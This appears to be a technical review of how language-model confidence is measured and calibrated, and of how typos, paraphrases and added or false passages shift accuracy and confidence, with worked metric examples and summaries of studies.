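# Confidence of language models under adversarial and perturbed inputs

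## How a language model's confidence is measured, and what it should do when the input changes

The confidence of a language model is a score, from 0 to 1 or from 0% to 100%, for how likely the model's answer is to be correct. A medical chatbot might withhold every answer below 60%, and a company might let a cheap model answer first and call an expensive one only when the cheap model's confidence is low. Such uses work only if a score of 80% means the same thing on every input. In practice, people misspell words and rephrase questions, search tools paste in irrelevant or false passages, users insist on wrong answers, and attackers write text to mislead the model. These are all perturbations, which are changes to the input that leave the correct answer the same. A perturbation can change the model's answer, its confidence, or both.

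A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, it picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The model has no single built-in measure of confidence, so researchers measure it at several points in this process, and the resulting scores are often inconsistent with each other.

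### Four kinds of confidence signal

Token-probability confidence comes straight from the probabilities of the output. On a multiple-choice question it can simply be the probability of the letter the model picks. For a longer answer the natural candidate is the product of the token probabilities, but that product shrinks as the answer grows, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

$$c_{\text{tok}} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}$$

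Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, and $T$ is the number of tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$.

This score measures how expected the wording is, which is only loosely related to how likely the answer is to be true. It also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and varied only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Rewording a prompt can therefore change token confidence greatly even when the answer stays the same.

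Verbal confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Measuring it requires only the model's text output, so it is popular for commercial systems that hide their token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced where the rating comes from, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found that the model's internal state at the line break directly after the answer already holds a confidence estimate, which the model retrieves when it later writes its rating. When they transplanted that state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same. They also found that verbal confidence reflects more than token probabilities, which accounted for only 10% of its variation, against 38% for the state after the answer.

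The confidence a language model expresses varies with how it is asked for, at least in small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule that penalised errors. The rank correlations between formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean that two formats ranked the answers identically. The stated number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, and in over a quarter of those cases the same model chose to pass.

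In a hybrid method called P(True), the model is asked whether its answer is true, and the probability it assigns to the token "True" is used as its confidence. Surveys classify this method differently because the question resembles verbal confidence, but the measurement is a token probability.

Consistency-based confidence requires several answers to the same question. The software draws each answer at random from the model's probabilities and checks how far they agree. If seven of ten samples give one answer, two give another and one a third, the leading answer gets a confidence of 0.7. A common alternative is entropy, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats as the starting point for sampling methods:

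$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

If ten sampled answers split into three groups with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 (in natural logarithms). If all ten are identical, it is 0. High entropy means low confidence, but converting it into a probability of being right takes a further step. Plain entropy treats "10 cents" and "$0.10" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the samples by meaning before adding up the shares, usually with a second model that checks whether two answers imply each other.

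*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sampling needs several full replies to every question, so it takes more compute than the alternatives. Agreement between replies can also mislead, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

The remaining kind of signal comes from inside the network. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states and outputs a probability that the answer is right. The simplest probe computes $c = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned from questions with known outcomes, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range 0 to 1. Probes take little compute to run, but they require access to the model's internals and, usually, labelled data.

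A probe may pick up a question's wording rather than the model's confidence. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and compared them with a classifier based only on which words the question contained. In 9 of 11 fact-recall settings, the probe did no better than this classifier at the layer where the probe first became informative. A probe that relies on wording could become unreliable when the wording changes.

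### Calibration, ranking, and why they come apart

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that get 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, giving larger bins more weight:

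$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their mean confidence.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five at 90% confidence and five at 70%. It gets all five right at 90% but only one right at 70%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the 90% bin and 0.5 in the 70% bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.30$, which is poor. The model's confidence is still quite informative, because all four wrong answers are in the 70% bin.

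AUROC measures that second property. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 6 right and 4 wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in 4, so the AUROC is $22/24 = 0.92$. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

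The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) also measures ordering, in a form closer to practical use. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) describes a process that works through the answers from least to most confident and replaces each with a correct one, while plotting the error rate that remains. The ratio compares the curve for a given confidence score with the curves for random order and for a perfect order that removes every error first:

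$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the score's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the perfect curve}}$$

For the ten answers, the error rate starts at 40%. If answers are replaced in random order, it falls steadily to zero and the area under the curve is 0.20. It reaches zero after four replacements in perfect order (area 0.08) and after five in the order given by the model's own confidence (area 0.10). The PRR is $(0.20 - 0.10)/(0.20 - 0.08) = 0.83$. A PRR of 0 means that the confidence ranks answers no better than random order, and a negative value means that wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, instead tracks the quality of the remaining answers and stops once half have been rejected, because high rejection rates inflate the score. PRR values from different papers are not always comparable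 because definitions vary slightly.

The Brier score mixes calibration and ordering. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Three ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers show how the measures differ.

| Confidence given to the two groups of five | ECE | Brier | AUROC | PRR |
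|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 100% and 20% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |

Relabelling 90% as 100% and 70% as 20% fixes the calibration without changing the ordering. Giving every answer 60%, the overall accuracy, also yields a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The Brier score distinguishes the two cases because it combines three parts: a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating right answers from wrong ones (called resolution), plus a constant set by how mixed the outcomes are. In the table, the sums are $0.13 - 0.16 + 0.24$ for the original scores, $0 - 0.16 + 0.24$ for the relabelled scores, and $0 - 0 + 0.24$ for the uniform 60%.

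Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared a probe with verbal confidence in an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts news events. The two ranked the forecasts almost equally well (AUROC 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for verbal confidence), but the probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Forecasts to which the model assigned a 93% probability in its answers came true 70% of the time.

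Ghosh and colleagues found the reverse on the 842 questions for which they had every signal. Verbal confidence had a better ECE than agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%. Sample agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score. ECE can also change substantially with the number of bins used to compute it. The probe's ECE was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

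Stretching or shifting the confidence scale doesn't change AUROC, so AUROC can also show whether a new input changes how answers rank by confidence. When Kim and Kang moved from the bare question to the original prompt, the AUROC of token confidence rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, from 0.57 to 0.76 on average. The surrounding text had changed which answers received the highest confidence, as well as the general level of confidence.

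In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on progressively more of a model's computation to test whether its internal signals help order answers. They might, because some of the information in the internal states is lost before the output. For one Qwen2.5 model on trivia questions, the meanings of 20 sampled answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, adding hidden states to 0.908, and adding attention patterns (which record how much the model draws on each earlier token) to 0.910. These gains were modest, and they nearly vanished on multiple-choice questions.

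### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single score, and the set contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. One method for multiple-choice questions uses 99 questions with known answers. It computes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option for each question, then takes the 90th smallest value as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. On average, the set contains the right option at least 90% of the time however bad the model's probabilities are, although a bad model produces large sets. The guarantee assumes the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old questions and the new one is equally likely. Setting the cutoff on clean questions and then testing on misspelled or manipulated ones violates that assumption,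 and the true rate can fall below 90% without warning.

An ordinary confidence threshold has the same weakness and offers no guarantee. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, set thresholds for 19 methods to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then tested them on trivia questions. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold on verbal confidence missed its target by an average of 17 percentage points when it was set on other questions from the same trivia dataset, and by 28 when it was set on school mathematics problems. For one of the sample-agreement methods, the average miss rose from 4 points to 17. Switching from mathematics to trivia is a far bigger change than a typo, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

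### What confidence should do when the input changes

Bakman and colleagues formally define an input change as a transformation that leaves the set of correct answers the same. This definition covers both a stray letter and a page of false news. A model should respond differently to each, so it helps to sort changes by how they affect the evidence the model is given.

A model's confidence should stay the same when a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't, as with a typo, a synonym or a different layout. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) make this a requirement and propose measures of it, but they add that confidence must still change when the model's answer changes in meaning. To show why, they simulated a confidence score that depended only on how hard the question was, not on the answer. It did very well on the usual measures, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC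 of 0.83, but it gave every answer to a given question the same confidence, so it could not distinguish a right answer to that question from a wrong one.

A model's confidence should not always stay the same when its input changes. A typo can damage the word that the answer depends on, and if the model then makes more mistakes, its confidence should fall.

Other changes add information, such as a retrieved article, an earlier conversation, or a user's remark that the answer is surely Sydney. Confidence in an answer should rise when a relevant and reliable passage supports it, fall when a credible source contradicts it, and stay the same when the added material is irrelevant. The forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the supplied articles mentioned the correct answer, and on roughly 30% when they did not, so a confidence score that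 ignored the articles would have been badly wrong. Removing a single article changed the model's stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases.

However, the model gave similar weight to bad evidence. Sarfati and colleagues inserted one fabricated article into each of 489 prompts. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it in 81% of the prompts, and mentioned the article without adopting its evidence in 15%. How far this counts as the model's error is debatable, because a plausible article is some evidence to any reader who cannot check it. But if confidence rises with any fluent text, it will be high even when the text is false.

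The remaining changes are those an adversary picks. An attacker may use the same kinds of typos or false passages as anyone else, but selects them for their effect. If 99 of 100 possible typos move confidence by 1 point and the last moves it by 40, random typos move it by an average of 1.4 points, while an attacker who can try all of them can move it by 40. Confidence should resist such changes by staying close to what the honest version of the input would justify. Average results under random noise are weak evidence that it will.

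### The arithmetic of confidence and accuracy

Whether a shift in confidence does harm depends on what accuracy did at the same time. Define overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy, so that a negative value means underconfidence. Then

$$\Delta\,\text{overconfidence} = \Delta\,\text{confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}$$

Suppose a model starts with 85% accuracy and 85% mean confidence. If typos lower its accuracy to 70% while its confidence stays at 85%, its overconfidence rises by $0 - (-15) = 15$ percentage points. Researchers who measured only confidence would conclude that the model was stable, even though its users would now be trusting it too much. The table gives other outcomes from the same starting point.

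| After the change | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence does not react | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| Confidence falls too little | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Confidence follows accuracy | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Only confidence falls | 85% | 60% | −25 points |

Initial calibration also matters. If a model is 10 points overconfident on clean inputs, a perturbation that lowers its confidence by 10 points without changing its accuracy will make it look better calibrated on average. This improvement is coincidental and doesn't show whether the confidence has become more informative.

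Average overconfidence can understate miscalibration because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. In the ten-answer example, mean confidence is 80% and accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 20 points on average. Its ECE is 30 points because the upper group was underconfident by 10. In general, the ECE is at least as large as the absolute value of average overconfidence. If a perturbation raised confidence on wrong answers and lowered it by the same amount on an equal number of right ones, average overconfidence would not change, but the AUROC could fall sharply.

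When the answers stay the same, accuracy cannot change, and the equation reduces to its confidence term. Kim and Kang tested this case by keeping every answer and its correctness label fixed. Mean token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. Confidence differed by an average of 58 points between the two conditions, entirely because of the text around the answer.

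## Typos and other surface errors

Typos, missing accents and stray spaces rarely stop a person from understanding a question, but they can lead a language model to a wrong answer. The model's confidence may not fall as much as its accuracy.

### From a mistyped letter to a changed confidence

One missing letter can change a model's decision. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), a small decision model classified the voice-assistant request "open temperature" as a weather query with 99.93% confidence. It classified "open temprature" as a request to play music, with 33% confidence.

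The problems caused by typos start in the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Suppose its vocabulary contains "temperature", "temp", "rat", "ure" and all the single letters, and it always takes the longest piece that fits.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| temperature | temperature |
| temprature | temp + rat + ure |

Real vocabularies are far larger and the exact split varies between models, but a frequent word commonly has its own token, while its misspelling breaks into several. The model has learned what "temperature" means largely through that one token. When the word is misspelled, the model has to assemble the meaning from three other tokens, one of which usually means something unrelated.

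Models are fairly good at recovering the meaning of text with surface errors. In *Brittlebench*, a test of how sensitive models are to the form of a prompt, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may tokenize two equivalent questions completely differently. Yet when they used a separate model to turn original and altered questions into vectors representing their meaning, the average similarity was 0.962, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Traces of the error still remain in a model's hidden states. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) trained a simple probe on these states to separate clean from misspelled questions, and it scored above 0.99 out of 1.

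The shifted hidden states then change the scores of the possible answers. With two options, confidence depends only on the lead $m$, which is the log score of the top option minus that of the other:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Suppose a model answers three questions correctly, and typos then take 0.6 off the right option's lead in each.

| Lead of the right option | Confidence before | Confidence after | Answer after |
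|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 → 3.4 | 98% | 97% | right |
| 1.0 → 0.4 | 73% | 60% | right |
| 0.3 → −0.3 | 57% | 57% | wrong |

Mean confidence falls by 5 points, but one answer in three is now wrong. Confidence is measured on whichever option ranks highest, so it can stay the same when two close options swap places and the answer goes from right to wrong. This is one way accuracy can fall faster than confidence. Typos also turn some wrong answers into right ones, which offsets part of the loss in accuracy over many questions.

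Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, measured this lead for six open models on French questions with misspelled words. Most misspellings had little effect, but a few had a large one. At the heavier of two levels of misspelling, the right answer's lead shrank by only 0.10 to 0.22 on average. Among answers that went from right to wrong, it shrank by 0.9 to 3.8.

As a control, the researchers deleted the affected words. Misspelling the words reduced the lead only 20% to 27% as much as deleting them did, so the models still got most of the meaning from the misspelled words. For answers that became wrong in the two smaller Gemma 3 models, however, misspelling a word did more harm than deleting it. Part of that difference is a selection effect, because this group includes only cases in which the misspelled version failed.

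### How much accuracy surface errors cost

Romanou and colleagues altered six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested eight models on them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Changes to words (typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, deleted function words) lowered accuracy by between 6.5 points (Claude Opus 4.5) and 9.4 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Paraphrases written by GPT-4o lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points for seven of the eight models, but by 5.7 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning.

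These figures overstate the effect of an ordinary typo, because each one is the loss from the worst change in its group, and the typo setting gave every word a 50% chance of an error. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, by roughly 2%. The contrast with paraphrases is still informative, because a paraphrase changes far more of the text than a typo. But paraphrases normally use correctly spelled words, and the researchers suggest that a paraphrase written by a language model may even make a question easier.

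Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing before it answered helped only a little. On the three most harmful word-level changes, this cut the model's average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

The effect of typos also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models with typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of words. Their generator imitates slips on each language's keyboard and leaves numbers unchanged. With typos in 10% of words, Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as on clean text. On mathematics problems, which take several steps, their accuracy fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% with typos in 70% of words. The models also handled these keyboard slips better than random letter errors, possibly because their training text contained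 many similar slips.

Both studies measured accuracy but not confidence.

### French text with missing accents, missing apostrophes and typos

Yu and colleagues measured both. They took 4,200 questions from seven French datasets and made two damaged copies of each. A third of the questions lost apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), a third lost accents ("ecole" for "école"), and the rest had letters swapped for neighbouring ones on the French keyboard. The lighter copy had errors in 5% of its words and the heavier one in 10%, except that apostrophe errors were half as frequent. Numbers were left intact. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen answer letter, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

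The table shows the results for the heavier copies. Its last column gives the share of right-to-wrong changes that came from the quarter of originally correct answers with the smallest gap in probability between the top two options.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | ECE, clean → damaged | Flips from the closest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74.0% | −1.8 | −1.0 | 4.7 → 5.6 | 86% |
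| Qwen3 14B | 78.4% | −1.3 | −1.5 | 6.5 → 6.0 | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.7% | −0.7 | −1.4 | 3.8 → 4.6 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4% | −1.3 | −1.1 | 24.0 → 24.2 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.9% | −1.2 | −0.8 | 16.4 → 16.8 | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.7% | −0.6 | −0.5 | 16.4 → 16.6 | 87% |

Accuracy fell more than confidence in four models and less in the two larger Qwen models, but overconfidence changed by less than a point in all of them. None of the changes in expected calibration error (ECE) was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Keyboard typos reduced accuracy the most, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones in the same family, but the quality of their probabilities did not consistently decline less.

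As expected, random errors mostly flip answers that had only a small lead over the alternatives. This can worsen calibration within a particular confidence range even when the overall calibration figure does not change. Among answers to which Qwen3 14B gave 40% to 50% confidence, mean confidence was about 46% on both clean and damaged text, but accuracy was 51% on the clean questions and 34% on the damaged ones.

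Such stability makes it plausible that a correction fitted on clean text will still work on damaged text. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides every log score $s_y$ by a constant $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{e^{s_y/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence by making the probabilities more even. It doesn't change the ranking of the options, so accuracy stays the same. For Qwen3 14B, the best value was 1.222 on both clean and heavily damaged questions. Across the six models, the two values never differed by more than about 4%. Using the clean-text temperature on heavily damaged questions cut the ECE from 5.6 to 2.4 points for Qwen3 8B and from 16.6 to 3.1 for Gemma 3 27B. Most of that gain came from correcting overconfidence that the Gemma models already had on clean text.

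The researchers also tried repairing the input with a spelling checker, LanguageTool, accepting only corrections that looked like one of their three error types. On the more heavily damaged copies, this recovered between 18% and 60% of the lost accuracy, depending on the model. For Qwen3 8B, the repairs fixed 83 answers but made 52 others wrong. On undamaged questions, the checker changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points, so running it on every input seems safe.

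Spelling correction alone left the Gemma models as overconfident as before. Combining it with temperature adjustment gave a lower (better) Brier score than either method alone, for every model and error level. For Qwen3 8B, the score on the copies with more errors was 0.388 with no correction, 0.384 with temperature adjustment, 0.378 with spelling correction and 0.374 with both. This score sums the errors over all the answer options, so it is not comparable with a Brier score for the chosen answer alone.

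### Thresholds set on clean text

Brom examined what happens when software acts on a model's confidence. The audit covered two typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option in one pass without writing an answer. Jev is a commercial model available only online. Laya is an open model whose multilingual version has 322 million parameters. Brom tested Laya as released and after further training (fine-tuning) on Portuguese voice-assistant requests. The task was to pick the user's intention from five options, in Portuguese or English.

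A company might let such a model act alone when its confidence is above a threshold and send everything else to a person. The threshold comes with a promise: at least 95% of the decisions the model takes alone will be right. Brom's main rule for choosing it looks at $n$ accepted test decisions, of which $c$ are right, and treats the true accuracy as uncertain:

$$\theta \mid c, n \sim \text{Beta}(c+1,\; n-c+1)$$

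The rule picks the lowest threshold at which $\theta$ is above 95% with 95% probability. A threshold needs at least 58 accepted decisions to qualify, even if all of them are correct.

Brom chose a threshold on each of 1,000 random samples of clean requests and applied these thresholds to other requests with added noise. The noise was keyboard typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of words (a neighbouring key, or a deleted, doubled or transposed letter), swapped neighbouring words, missing capitals and punctuation, and missing accents. A mixed version combined all of these. The last two columns of the table give the share of the 1,000 thresholds at which accuracy among accepted decisions was below 95%.

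| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, mixed noise at 10% | Broken promises, clean | Broken promises, mixed noise at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Laya, released | Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, released | English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |
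| Laya, fine-tuned | English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

The guarantee did not hold in 11 of the 12 conditions with typos or mixed noise for the fine-tuned Laya, and in 9 of them for Jev. A second rule failed in the same way, because its formal guarantee, like that of conformal prediction, assumes exchangeable data.

In the Portuguese rows, Jev and the fine-tuned Laya were both right 93.9% of the time on noisy text, but accuracy among accepted decisions fell below the promised 95% in 15% of cases for Jev and in all cases for Laya. This is probably because their thresholds filtered out different shares of decisions. The fine-tuned Laya was so accurate on clean text that its threshold accepted about 999 of every 1,000 decisions, so accuracy among accepted decisions was almost the same as overall accuracy and fell below 95% with it. Jev was only just accurate enough on clean text, so its threshold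 held back about 25 of the least certain decisions in every 1,000, which left some margin. A model that is more accurate on clean text can therefore have a threshold that is less reliable on noisy text.

Brom then searched for harmful typos instead of adding random ones. At each step, the search applied the typo that most reduced the probability of the original decision. On 200 Portuguese requests, one typo changed 27.5% of the fine-tuned Laya's decisions, two changed 59%, and three changed 77.5%. For the released version, the figures were 69%, 88% and 96%.

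Confidence on the clean text did not indicate which decisions the attack would change. The median clean confidence among the changed decisions was 99.99%, but about nine in ten of the model's answers to Portuguese requests scored 97% or more anyway. Confidence after the attack was sometimes more useful. It fell to 33% in the "temprature" example, low enough for most thresholds to stop the decision, but two Portuguese examples ended in wrong decisions with confidence of 90% or more.

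### Diffusion models and quantized models

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, beginning with the positions it is most certain of. Yadav and colleagues tested two diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and DREAM 7B, and two left-to-right models. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer.

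On school mathematics problems with swapped letters, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, while its mean confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. Its ECE rose from 0.43 to 0.61, an increase almost equal to the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence. AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, fell from 0.67 to 0.58. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.13 but did not change the AUROC.

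The researchers think the model turns the garbled question into a coherent one and solves that, so its confidence reflects how internally consistent the solution is. The model's hidden states still contain some information about correctness. A probe on the hidden states of the answer raised the AUROC on noisy questions to 0.67, although such probes helped on only five of eleven benchmarks. Measuring agreement with ten further samples gave a much higher AUROC of 0.84 but required ten more runs of the model.

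| Model | Type | AUROC, clean | AUROC, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | diffusion | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| DREAM 7B | diffusion | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | ordinary | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that noise damages the ranking more in diffusion models, but the table supports only a weaker claim. Both diffusion models ended up lower than both ordinary ones, although Llama 3, an ordinary model, fell the most of the four.

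Real misspellings did less harm, with LLaDA's AUROC falling only from 0.67 to 0.63 when the researchers replaced words with misspellings from a Wikipedia list. They attribute the milder effect to the fact that these misspellings left numbers intact. This matters for the main result too, because a swap that turns 48 into 84 changes the problem, and an answer to the new problem is not an error caused by spelling. However, accuracy with real misspellings was 76.5%, well above the 56% on clean text in the main experiment. Something besides the typos probably differed between the two runs, so the comparison is only rough.

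Quantized models store their weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi et al., 2026) compared Llama 3 8B with five versions of it quantized to 4 bits, using trivia questions altered in 15 ways, from typos to emoji and inserted slang. The 4-bit versions kept nearly the same accuracy, and with three of the five quantization methods, entropy separated right from wrong answers better (a higher AUROC) than in the full model. The paper concludes that quantization makes models more robust to such input. The higher AUROC on altered questions doesn't establish that by itself, since 4-bit models also tended to rank answers well on unaltered ones.

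### Why some studies find confidence robust to typos

In the French study, ECE hardly changed. In the 19-method comparison by Bakman and colleagues (covered in a later section), one or two typos barely changed how well confidence ranked the answers. Still, Brom's thresholds failed, and LLaDA's ranking was close to chance.

| Study | Dose | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 2.5% to 10% of words | pick an answer letter | ECE | rose by 0.9 points at most |
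| Brom | 5% to 20% of words | pick one of five intentions | 95% threshold | failed in 20 of 24 tests of Jev and the fine-tuned Laya |
| Yadav and colleagues | swapped letters, some probably in numbers | solve a mathematics problem | AUROC | fell from 0.67 to 0.58 |

The choice of measure explains most of the conflict between the first two rows. Typos and mixed noise lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, and the heavier French errors lowered it by 0.6 to 1.8, so the losses were similar. A loss of that size changes an average such as ECE only slightly. A fixed threshold, however, either meets its target or misses it, and one that gives 96% accuracy on clean text fails as soon as accuracy among accepted answers drops by more than a point. AUROC may not reveal this failure either, because it would not change if all the answers became slightly less reliable together.

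The diffusion result depends more on the task and the kind of error. A misreading has more chances to cause further errors when a model solves a problem in several steps than when it picks a multiple-choice answer, and damaged numbers change the problem itself. The amount of noise alone is a poor predictor. As the severity of the letter swaps rose from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 on the researchers' scale, LLaDA's AUROC was 0.63, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.67. At the heaviest noise, its confidence ranked answers about as well as on clean text, although accuracy kept falling.

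Results also conflict on whether a model's confidence on the clean input shows which answers are fragile. It did in the French study, where most of the answers that changed were ones the model had only narrowly preferred, but not in Brom's attack. The French errors were random, and a random error rarely hits the word on which a confident answer depends, whereas an attack like Brom's searches for that word. Confidence on the clean input is therefore some guide to the effect of ordinary typing, but little protection against someone who picks the typos. Other searches pick typos to change the confidence that a model states in words.

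## Paraphrases and changes of prompt wording

Ordinary paraphrases lower most models' accuracy only slightly in Brittlebench, but they can still change confidence. The effect depends partly on which part of the prompt changes, and the term "prompt sensitivity" is often used for three different changes.

| What is reworded | Example | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "Who wrote Emma?" → "Emma is a novel by which author?" | answer, accuracy, confidence |
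| The instruction to answer | "Answer the question" → "Provide an answer for the question" | answer, accuracy, confidence |
| The request for confidence, after the answer | "How likely is your answer to be right?" → "How certain are you?" | stated confidence only |

A shift in confidence may be justified if the new wording also changes the answer. If only the request for confidence changes, the shift comes from the wording or from random sampling. Many experiments do not separate these cases. Kim and Kang point out that studies that change the prompt usually also change the answer whose confidence they measure.

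### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues define three measures that need no information about which answers are right. Robustness is about the instruction to answer. The question stays the same, the model answers it under several equivalent instructions, and the measure keeps only the instructions that produce the same answer in meaning as a default one. It then averages the spread of confidence over $N$ questions:

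$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}_i$$

Here $\text{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation of the confidences for question $i$. Suppose a model gives the same answer under three instructions, with confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85. The mean is 0.85, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.05^2 + 0.05^2 + 0^2)/3} \approx 0.041$ and the robustness is about 0.959.

This scale makes confidence look more stable than it is. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so the lowest possible robustness is 0.5, not 0. Averaging over questions can also hide severe failures. If confidence stays the same on nine questions, but on a tenth it is 0% under half the instructions and 100% under the other half, robustness is still 0.95.

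Stability uses the same formula with a single prompt and several sampled answers. It measures how much confidence varies within the largest group of answers that share a meaning, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest".

Sensitivity measures whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer does. It compares the largest group of same-meaning answers with the smallest:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|D_i(\text{largest}, \text{smallest}) - D_i(\text{largest}, \text{largest})\big|$$

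$D_i$ is the average absolute difference in confidence over all pairs with one answer from each group. If the largest group has confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and the smallest has a single answer at 0.5, $D_i$ is $(0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35$. The average difference within the largest group is $(0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.05$, counting each answer's comparison with itself. The sensitivity is $0.35 - 0.05 = 0.30$.

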